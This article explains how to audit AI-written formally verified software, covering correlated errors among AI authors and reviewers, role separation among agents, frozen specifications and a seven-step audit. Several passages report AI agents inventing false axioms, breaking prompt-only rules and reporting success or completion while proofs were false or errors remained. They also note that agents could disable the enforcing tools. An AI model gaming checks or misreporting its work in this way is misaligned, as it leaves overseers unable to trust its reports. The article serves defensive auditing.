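To see how far off the estimate could be, suppose there were 60 defects. Neither auditor can recognise 20 of them, and the auditors find the other 40 independently, with success rates of 82.5 and 75 percent. On average they would find 33 and 30 defects, with about 25 in common. These are almost exactly the observed numbers, so the overlap cannot distinguish this case, in which 22 defects remain, from one in which only two do.

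Sixteen of the 38 defects were in one repository, and Ye and colleagues caution that defects with the same root cause are not independent. An auditor who finds one will probably find the others. The estimate of 39.6 is best read as a lower limit. It covers only the kinds of defects that the audit can prove, which exclude specifications that are merely too weak.

### Independent authors who make the same mistakes

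Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. The method works well if the versions fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, without discussing it. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson first required every program to pass 200 random tests, then ran each program on a million more. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the tests.

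If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on a given test is

P = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no program fails and that exactly one does. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the formula predicts that at least two programs would fail together on 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, an excess of about 100 standard deviations. On some inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

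Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, who designed it, responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

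Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs to compute the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the faulty program gives the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs, and in programs by agents from different companies. If one such agent wrote the specification and another wrote the code, both could use the wrong circle and the proof could still succeed.

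Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting, since it lowered the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than two thirds of the groups never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, and most of the remaining failures came from mistakes that programs shared.

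### How correlated language models are

Larger comparisons show the same pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models, several of them fairly old. Voting among five solutions achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24 percent when one model wrote all five. Failures coincided even more often on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, where testers most need an independent check. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to prevent shared faults among human programmers.

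Stronger models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted the errors it shared with them.

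Forecasting gives a rough idea of how large ρ could be. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Predicting events is a different task from reading a standard, but if ρ were also 0.77 for reading a standard, two authors would share the one-in-twenty misreading about one time in 26.

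Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

One counterexample shows that a specification is wrong, however many reviewers approved it. In Vero's audit, one agent proved that two specifications contradicted each other, though the people who had approved them had seen nothing wrong. So a second AI reviewer is more useful when asked to find an input on which the specification gives the wrong result than when asked whether the specification looks right. The reviewer still has to look in the right place, and someone has to know what the right result is.

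### Separating the roles

In November 2026, Philipp described a project that puts several of these ideas into practice. Its agents built verified programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. As described earlier, Verus normally accepts Z3's verdict without a proof that anyone could recheck. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* therefore requires the solver to supply a certificate, a list of steps that a small program can follow. Take these four conditions:

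1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y satisfies all four conditions. The certificate needs two steps. The first derives x from conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y and condition 2 would forbid it. The second combines x with conditions 3 and 4 to reach a contradiction, because when x is true, one condition requires y and the other forbids it. Each step names the conditions it uses, so the checking program never has to search, which keeps it small enough to verify.

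The project divides the work as follows:

| Who | Task | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Chooses what to build and reviews each specification | Doesn't review the code or proofs |
| Reviewing agents | Look for counterexamples to a specification before the project freezes it | Have to work without access to each other's output |
| Implementing agents | Write the code and proofs | Can't change a frozen specification, only report a conflict with evidence |
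| An integrating agent | Reruns every check from a clean copy | Can't accept an implementing agent's report as evidence |

For most certificate formats, separate agents wrote two checkers, one in Isabelle and one in Rust verified with Verus. When both run, a false certificate passes only if both wrongly accept it. A trust manifest lists every assumption marker and unverified component, and a tool rejects the work if the code doesn't match the list. A list like this would also suit the SPARK project, where some exclusions from proof were legitimate and others were evasions.

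This arrangement greatly reduces what a person has to read. The specifications are about 5,100 lines, half in Isabelle and half in matching Verus definitions, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The new programs certified all 3,726 Z3 answers that Verus had relied on for the three checking programs and 17 small examples. The project also exposed faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

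A specification of what Verus's queries to Z3 mean failed four of its six reviews by agents before the project froze it, even though the tool built on it reported full success every time. In the fourth review, an agent constructed a false query that the tools reported as both validated and certified, because two programs interpreted the same symbol differently.

But almost all the agents used the same model, and the rest used models from the same family. Philipp acknowledges that separate sessions don't make their errors independent. Different proof checkers limit the effect of shared errors on proofs, but specifications and reviews have no such safeguard, and six reviews by similar models may all have missed the same defect. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair. The experiments with mixed groups of models suggest that this would help, but that errors would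 still be far from fully independent.

The tools that enforced the division of roles were weaker than the verified programs. In the project's own test with planted defects, none got past the verified checkers, but several got past the tools that protect specifications and look for assumption markers. Philipp then closed those gaps. But the tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

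Freezing a specification also doesn't make it correct. For one family of logic programs, the project checked its specification without relying on the agents' reading of the rules. It computed the answers the specification implied for 958 small programs, many of them random, and found that they all matched the output of clingo, an established solver. Clingo's developers could have made any mistake the agents made, but they had worked out the rules independently, as OpenSSH's developers had.

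## How to audit AI-written verified software

Suppose an AI agent delivers the message decoder as a Lean project. It contains encode, decode and feed with their specifications and proofs, a faster replacement for read4, and a shell that reads from sockets. The agent reports that everything verifies. An auditor has to work out what the team can rely on.

The paper in which Kobeissi examined libcrux and hpke-rs includes a short method for this. Red Sky Alliance summarises its four steps:

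1. Find the verification boundary, by searching for annotations that keep code out of the proofs and for build settings that accept modules unchecked.
2. Compare the specifications with the published standards, especially constants, required steps and bounds on values.
3. Confirm that the proof obligations really reach the solver.
4. Compare the public documentation with the build settings.

The method requires only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. The second step would have exposed the wrong decompression constant in libcrux, and the third would have exposed the false lemma about 12-bit numbers. But Kobeissi designed the method around bugs already found, so nobody knows how well it works on new code. It also doesn't involve running the program. For the nine of the thirteen bugs that were in unverified code, the method shows an auditor where to look but not what is wrong.

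A fuller audit keeps these checks and adds tests of the running program. The order of its seven steps matters, because a flawless recheck of the proofs is of little use if nobody has read the theorem.

### 1. Draw the boundary and list every trusted item

The auditor runs scripts that search the source and its imports for axioms, assumption markers and replacements, and reads the build file to see which modules the checker skips. The result is an inventory. For the decoder it contains:

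- the specification, and the format document it should match
- Lean's kernel, the external checker nanoda, comparator and its sandbox
- the three standard axioms
- read4Fast, and the replacements in Lean's own library that the program uses
- Lean's compiler, the C compiler, the linker and Lean's runtime
- the socket loop and its buffers
- the operating system, the network and the processor

Each entry needs a version, a reason to believe that the item works, and the name of whoever checked it.

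A good model is seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an inventory for the verified operating system kernel:

| Item | Assumption | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM | It is correct | Manual review |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | It puts the kernel into the right initial state | Manual review; the developers proved an earlier version correct |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they don't affect what the kernel does | Manual review |
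| Virtual memory | The proof includes every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally | The developers' judgement |
| Hardware | It matches the formal model, and nobody has tampered with it | Left to the user |
| Devices that access memory directly | They are absent or don't overwrite the kernel | Users must verify the drivers |
| Side channels (confidentiality proof only) | The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | None: the model leaves out timing |

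Users have to check some of the assumptions on this list themselves. For example, a device that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs apply only if somebody has verified its driver. The compiler and linker are missing from the list because, on some processors, an automatic tool verifies their output. The proofs also assume that their logic is consistent and that the prover works, but the seL4 project considers the items in the table much more likely to cause trouble.

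s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of verified machine code for cryptographic arithmetic, records for each risk what the developers do about it and what remains. One risk is that the formal model of the processor is wrong. In every automated build, a program therefore runs random instructions on both the model and a real chip, for 30 minutes on eight cores. The developers acknowledge that this can't cover every combination of operands.

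An axiom can be true only for certain configurations of the program. The Ethereum Foundation describes one in the proofs about SP1, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic proofs of its own execution. The axiom states that a memory-protection feature is off. With the feature on, instructions can run without a check against the loaded program, so an auditor has to confirm that it is off in the deployed system.

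An inventory of assumptions cannot show that it is complete, because a script finds only the markers it was written to find, and people list only the assumptions they have thought of.

### 2. Approve the specification and freeze it

A person has to do this step, preferably someone who knows the format and had no part in the agent's work. The reviewer compares the specification with a source outside the project, here the agreed format document and recorded messages from existing clients, to check, for example, whether the length includes its own four bytes and which byte comes first. The tests for weak and vacuous specifications described earlier also help.

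The reviewer may also find decisions that nobody has made, such as how long a message the server should accept. The reviewer might lower the limit from 2³² bytes to 1,048,576 and require `feed` to report an error when a client announces a longer message.

Some specifications are much easier to review than others. For most of s2n-bignum, the specification is a short formula such as (m·n) mod p, so the code and the formula are unlikely to share a mistake. The specifications of its hash functions look more like programs, and the developers consider errors in them harder to rule out, so published conformance tests are more important for those functions.

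After approval, the reviewer records a cryptographic hash of the specification and of every definition it uses, and an automatic check rejects any change. Telling the agent not to change them isn't enough. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes an early version of its system with three rules: don't change the specification, don't invent axioms and don't break other modules. A program enforced the rule about the specification, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The other two rules were only in the prompt, and the agent broke both.

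An agent that finds a mistake in a frozen specification needs a way to report it. In the later version of that system, an agent can report that a specification is false, but the system accepts the report only with a machine-checked counterexample.

The approval records a name, a date and a hash, but it can't show that the format document is right or that the reviewer understood it.

### 3. Recheck the proofs in a clean environment

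A machine can do this step. It takes a fresh copy of the project, installs fixed versions of the tools and checks every module, without old caches or settings that skip proofs. For the decoder, comparator carries out most of this step, with nanoda switched on. Under Lean's conditions, the auditor must control the build file and everything that the challenge file imports, and must not run comparator with administrator rights.

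The agent's own report is no substitute for an audit. In the early system just mentioned, the agent reported success on 97.1 percent of the verification conditions for Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. A manual audit then found 11 proofs that rested on invented axioms, ten of them false. One of the axioms stated, without any precondition, that any bytes are the compressed form of any point. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

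The current system runs eight automatic checks during the work. At the end, a recheck in a fresh container reported 2,031 successful checks, no errors and 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. Without these controls, the same model also reported that it was finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. The last checks it completed had covered only individual modules.

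An auditor who copies these checks should compare the full text of each assumption. One of the eight checks compares only the names of axioms, so the system relies on another check to stop an agent from rewriting an axiom under its old name. A third check counts the `assume` and `external_body` markers, so in principle it would pass a submission that removed a harmless marker and added a harmful one.

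Once the assumptions are on a list, the team can ask the agent to prove them. For Curve25519-dalek, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 invented axioms in fresh sessions, for 45 dollars. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, had Claude verify a Rust list in which every node records both its neighbours. The work started with 75 `assume` statements:

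- Adding facts to the invariant, with five new lemmas, removed 17.
- Saving intermediate results before Z3 lost access to them removed 44.
- Supplying explicit examples removed 3.

The last 11 all concerned the link between following a chain of nodes and a node's position in the list, which Claude couldn't prove. Verus reported no errors even with those 11 in place.

Antoneac and colleagues then wrote reusable instructions for agents and tried them on several list designs:

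| How the list is stored | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 |
| Array | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| Slot map | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 |

The last two contain no `assume` statements, but each rests on eight axioms, which a count of `assume` statements alone would miss. The runs show that an agent's first verified version may contain dozens of assumptions that another attempt can avoid. They don't show how much the instructions helped, because the runs also differ in model and settings.

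The recheck produces a log of tool versions, hashes and axioms. The recheck can't establish that the theorem states the intended property or that the compiled program behaves as the definitions specify.

### 4. List replacements and compare the logic with the compiled code

The auditor lists every replacement the program can reach and asks the agent to prove that each one equals the definition it replaces. For read4Fast, an exhaustive test could be nearly as good, because four bytes have only 4,294,967,296 possible values. A program that tries ten million per second can compare read4 with read4Fast on all of them in about seven minutes. Most functions have far too many inputs for this, so the auditor has to choose a sample.

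Amazon tests the production code for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what, against a verified model. The developers model each core component in Lean and prove properties of the model, for example that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. They write the production code separately, in Rust. According to AWS, a program then generates millions of random inputs and checks that the model and the code give the same output for each.

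Cedar's core model is 1,600 lines of Lean and its production code is 11,600 lines of Rust, according to a talk on luxas.dev. Tests run both for about 12 hours every night on new combinations of schemas, data and policies. The model takes 5 microseconds per test, according to the Lean project, so one processor could run it on up to 8.6 billion cases a night, though generating the inputs and running the Rust code also take time. While writing the proofs, the developers found and fixed four bugs in the component that checks policies for errors.

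*Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes a different Amazon authorization engine, verified in Dafny and compiled to Java. Before deployment, its developers ran comparison tests on it with 10¹⁵ samples from production. These tests are very strong evidence about ordinary traffic but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker can send a request unlike any of those samples.

The auditor also has to confirm that the verified code runs. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* covers verified machine code for arithmetic in Jolt, a system for producing cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Another program, Akita, uses the same number type, but its build leaves out the option that selects the verified code, so it runs ordinary Rust code that the theorems don't cover. A script can search a finished program for the exact bytes in the theorem, but a match doesn't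 show that the program executes them.

### 5. Fuzz the shell and the runtime

An AI agent can do most of this work, since a reproducible crash is good evidence no matter who finds it. The fuzzer should not only detect crashes but also check that the server delivers exactly the messages the client sent.

Tests can try every way of splitting a short stream into reads. "hello" followed by "ok" takes 15 bytes, with 14 places between bytes where a read could end, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to split the stream. A test that controls what each read returns can try all of them on the real socket loop. Other tests should break connections halfway, interrupt reads, send impossible lengths and mix several clients.

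The auditor should reduce each crash to a small example to find out which layer is at fault. Gopinathan's blog, kirancodes, gives a five-line Lean program that triggers the memory bug found by fuzzing lean-zip. The program uses nothing from lean-zip, so the fault must be in Lean. The same pattern occurred in Lean's function for getting random bytes.

Fuzzing also tests limits that a specification leaves out. According to Cedar's documentation, its specification doesn't restrict the size of policies or requests, so a service that accepts them from outside has to set its own limits.

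This step leaves the inputs, the build settings and the number of runs unchecked. It can't rule out a bug that only a few values trigger.

### 6. Test against independent implementations

To test the decoder, the auditor needs a client that other people wrote from the same format document, not one written by the AI model that wrote the decoder. The client and server exchange messages, and the auditor keeps the recordings as tests.

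bshastry reports about 181 million comparisons among five implementations of the ML-KEM key exchange, including libcrux. Cryspen's proofs make a mathematical mistake in libcrux less likely, as bshastry acknowledges. But the C code in Signal comes from libcrux through several translation tools, and the comparisons test what those tools produced.

The large number doesn't measure how much of each library the tests exercised, so bshastry doesn't present it as a measure of coverage. A fuzzer normally favours inputs that reach new code, but this one could observe only the hundred or so lines of Go that called the libraries. It ran out of new paths there within about a minute, and its inputs were random from then on.

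Even thorough comparisons can't reveal a mistake that all the implementations share.

### 7. Repeat the audit when anything changes

Automated builds can repeat most of the audit steps. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, describes a project that runs four verification tools on every proposed change. Each run records which functions have a proof, whether the proof succeeded and which tool checked it.

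If the specification changes, the auditor repeats the whole audit. If the decoder's shell changes, they update the inventory and repeat the fuzzing and the tests with other clients. A new version of Lean may change the kernel, the compiler and the runtime together, so the auditor repeats steps 3 to 6.

A successful build in one place doesn't cover copies built elsewhere. The theorems about s2n-bignum concern exact bytes, but other projects assemble the source files on their own, and no systematic check compares the resulting bytes with the verified ones. The auditor should therefore record a hash of the program that users receive.

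Automatic repetition can't detect a change outside the project. If the client's developers revise the format, every check on the server may still pass.

### The result for the decoder

a16z crypto uses four words with fixed meanings to describe evidence. "Proven" means that a proof assistant derived the claim, and "checked" that a tool compared two things and would have rejected a difference. "Tested" means that a program tried selected cases, and "trusted" that the claim simply assumes the item works. Human review needs a fifth word, "reviewed". If the decoder's audit goes well, the result might look like this:

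| Layer | Question | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Does it describe the agreed format? | Reviewed by a named person; tested on recorded messages | The format document is ambiguous or out of date |
| Frozen files | Did the agent change the approved statement? | Checked by hash and by comparator | The approved statement was wrong |
| Proof | Does the theorem follow from acceptable axioms? | Proven, with two checkers and three standard axioms | One false proof fools both checkers |
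| Replacements | Does the fast code equal the definitions? | Proven for read4Fast; trusted for Lean's library | Another mismatch like the one in string slicing |
| Compiler | Does the program compute what the definitions say? | Tested with two C compilers | Both builds share Lean's own compiler |
| Runtime | Does it handle extreme sizes? | Tested by fuzzing with memory checks | Faults that only rare values trigger |
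| Shell | Does each chunk reach feed once, in order, with the right buffer? | Reviewed; tested on all 16,384 cuts of a short stream | Rare timing when many clients connect |
| Resources | Can clients exhaust the memory? | Tested at the message limit | 10,000 stalled clients could hold about 10.5 gigabytes |
| Other software | Do other people's clients understand the server? | Tested in both directions | Both sides misread the same sentence |
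| Operating system and hardware | Do they behave as documented? | Trusted | Faults in either |

Only two of the ten rows contain the word "proven". The table also shows that the team's next task is to limit the number of connections.

### How libcrux and Amazon's library compare

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, parts of which have proofs. The same types of failure arise in both projects, but Kobeissi found that the projects handle them very differently.

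| | libcrux | AWS-LC |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describes the proofs for each package, but listed a module as fully verified that the build skipped | Lists verified operations, processors and caveats, with machine-readable records |
| Proofs run on every change | Required, according to Bhargavan, but the default build skipped slow modules | Yes, according to Red Sky Alliance |
| Stated scope | Only the verified modules, according to Bhargavan's reply | Only some algorithms, on some processors |

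The projects differ in how clearly they describe their proofs, not necessarily in how much they prove. AWS has published a long list of caveats. For example, its proofs for AES-GCM encryption covered only data in whole 16-byte blocks and left out the additional data that the method can authenticate. For some elliptic-curve operations, the proofs used one specification of the underlying arithmetic, while the library ran s2n-bignum code verified against another. The overall result holds only if that code meets both specifications.

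Amazon's library also imports ML-KEM code from mlkem-native, a project with its own document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs. People connected the theorems about that code's machine code to the contracts for its C code by hand, and no proof checker has confirmed the connection. libcrux has similar gaps, but users of Amazon's library can at least learn about theirs without reading the build files.

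The comparison may no longer be fair to libcrux, because Bhargavan announced in February 2026 that Cryspen had started revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

### Where to spend the effort

Known bugs in verified systems cluster at the interfaces between verified code and everything else, as in the 2017 study of distributed systems. But auditors have also searched those interfaces the most, and Bhargavan considers it a strength of formal verification that reviewers can concentrate on the unverified parts. The number of bugs found in each part of a system therefore depends partly on how much people searched it.

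An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the shell and the specification contain ten bugs each, and an hour of review finds each remaining bug with a probability of 10 percent. Auditors spend nine hours on the shell and one on the specification. On average they find

10 × (1 − 0.9⁹) ≈ 6.1 bugs in the shell and 10 × 0.1 = 1 in the specification.

The next hour should go to the specification, where about 9 bugs remain, compared with about 3.9 in the shell. Both started with the same number of bugs, even though the shell looks six times worse.

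Some evidence avoids this bias. Csmith generated its test programs without regard to which parts of CompCert had proofs, and the wrong-code bugs it found were all in the unproved part. HACL\* users ran the whole library for nine years, and most of the bugs they reported were in its small unverified part. So interfaces probably do have more bugs per line than proved code. But specifications can still be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) found errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs.

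For AI-written software, human reviewers should spend their time first on the specification, since machines can do most of the proof checking, fuzzing and comparison. Reviewers should examine the shell next, after the team has made it as small as possible. Reading proofs that two independent checkers have accepted is the least useful way to spend an expert's time.

### What certification standards ask for

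Some industries already have rules about proofs, and the seL4 paper summarises several. Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires formal models at its highest level but accepts an informal argument that the code matches the design. In aviation, the DO-333 supplement requires a notation with an exact meaning, a sound method of analysis and a justification for every assumption. Another, DO-330, covers tools and has the strictest rules for those whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, because they could insert an error.

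The requirements in this summary don't mention AI and apply no matter who wrote the proof, so an agent's axioms would need the same justification as an engineer's. The rules on tools suggest treating an agent that writes only proofs differently from one that writes the flight software. The proof-writing agent adds nothing to the aircraft, and a proof checker can check its proofs. An agent writing flight software could insert an error, so its role looks more like that of a code generator. This is an inference from general rules, and a certification authority might disagree.

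### What an audit report may claim

Software can be called "formally verified" without anyone having proved anything about it. Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, testing a program against a formal specification can count as formal verification, according to seL4.

Large counts of verified functions need the same care. Cook and colleagues report that an automatic tool verified 11,970 functions in Rust's standard library. For most of them, the tool only ruled out certain kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. Only 989 functions, about 3 percent of the library's 33,955, have proofs against contracts that state what the function requires and guarantees. Cook and colleagues make this distinction, but a reader who sees only the headline figure could easily miss it.

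A short claim can still be precise. AWS (2024) states its result for two elliptic-curve algorithms in one sentence that names the exact object code, the two types of processor and the mathematical specification that the code's results match. It then lists three main assumptions: the processor model is accurate, the specification is right and the proof assistant works. a16z crypto also gives examples of sentences to avoid, such as "the final binary is verified".

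For the decoder, this sentence claims too much:

"The message server is formally verified."

This one matches the evidence:

"The kernels of Lean 4.34.0 and nanoda accept a proof that `feed` returns exactly the messages a client encoded, up to 1,048,576 bytes each, however the network divides the stream. We tested the compiled server and its socket code but did not prove them correct."
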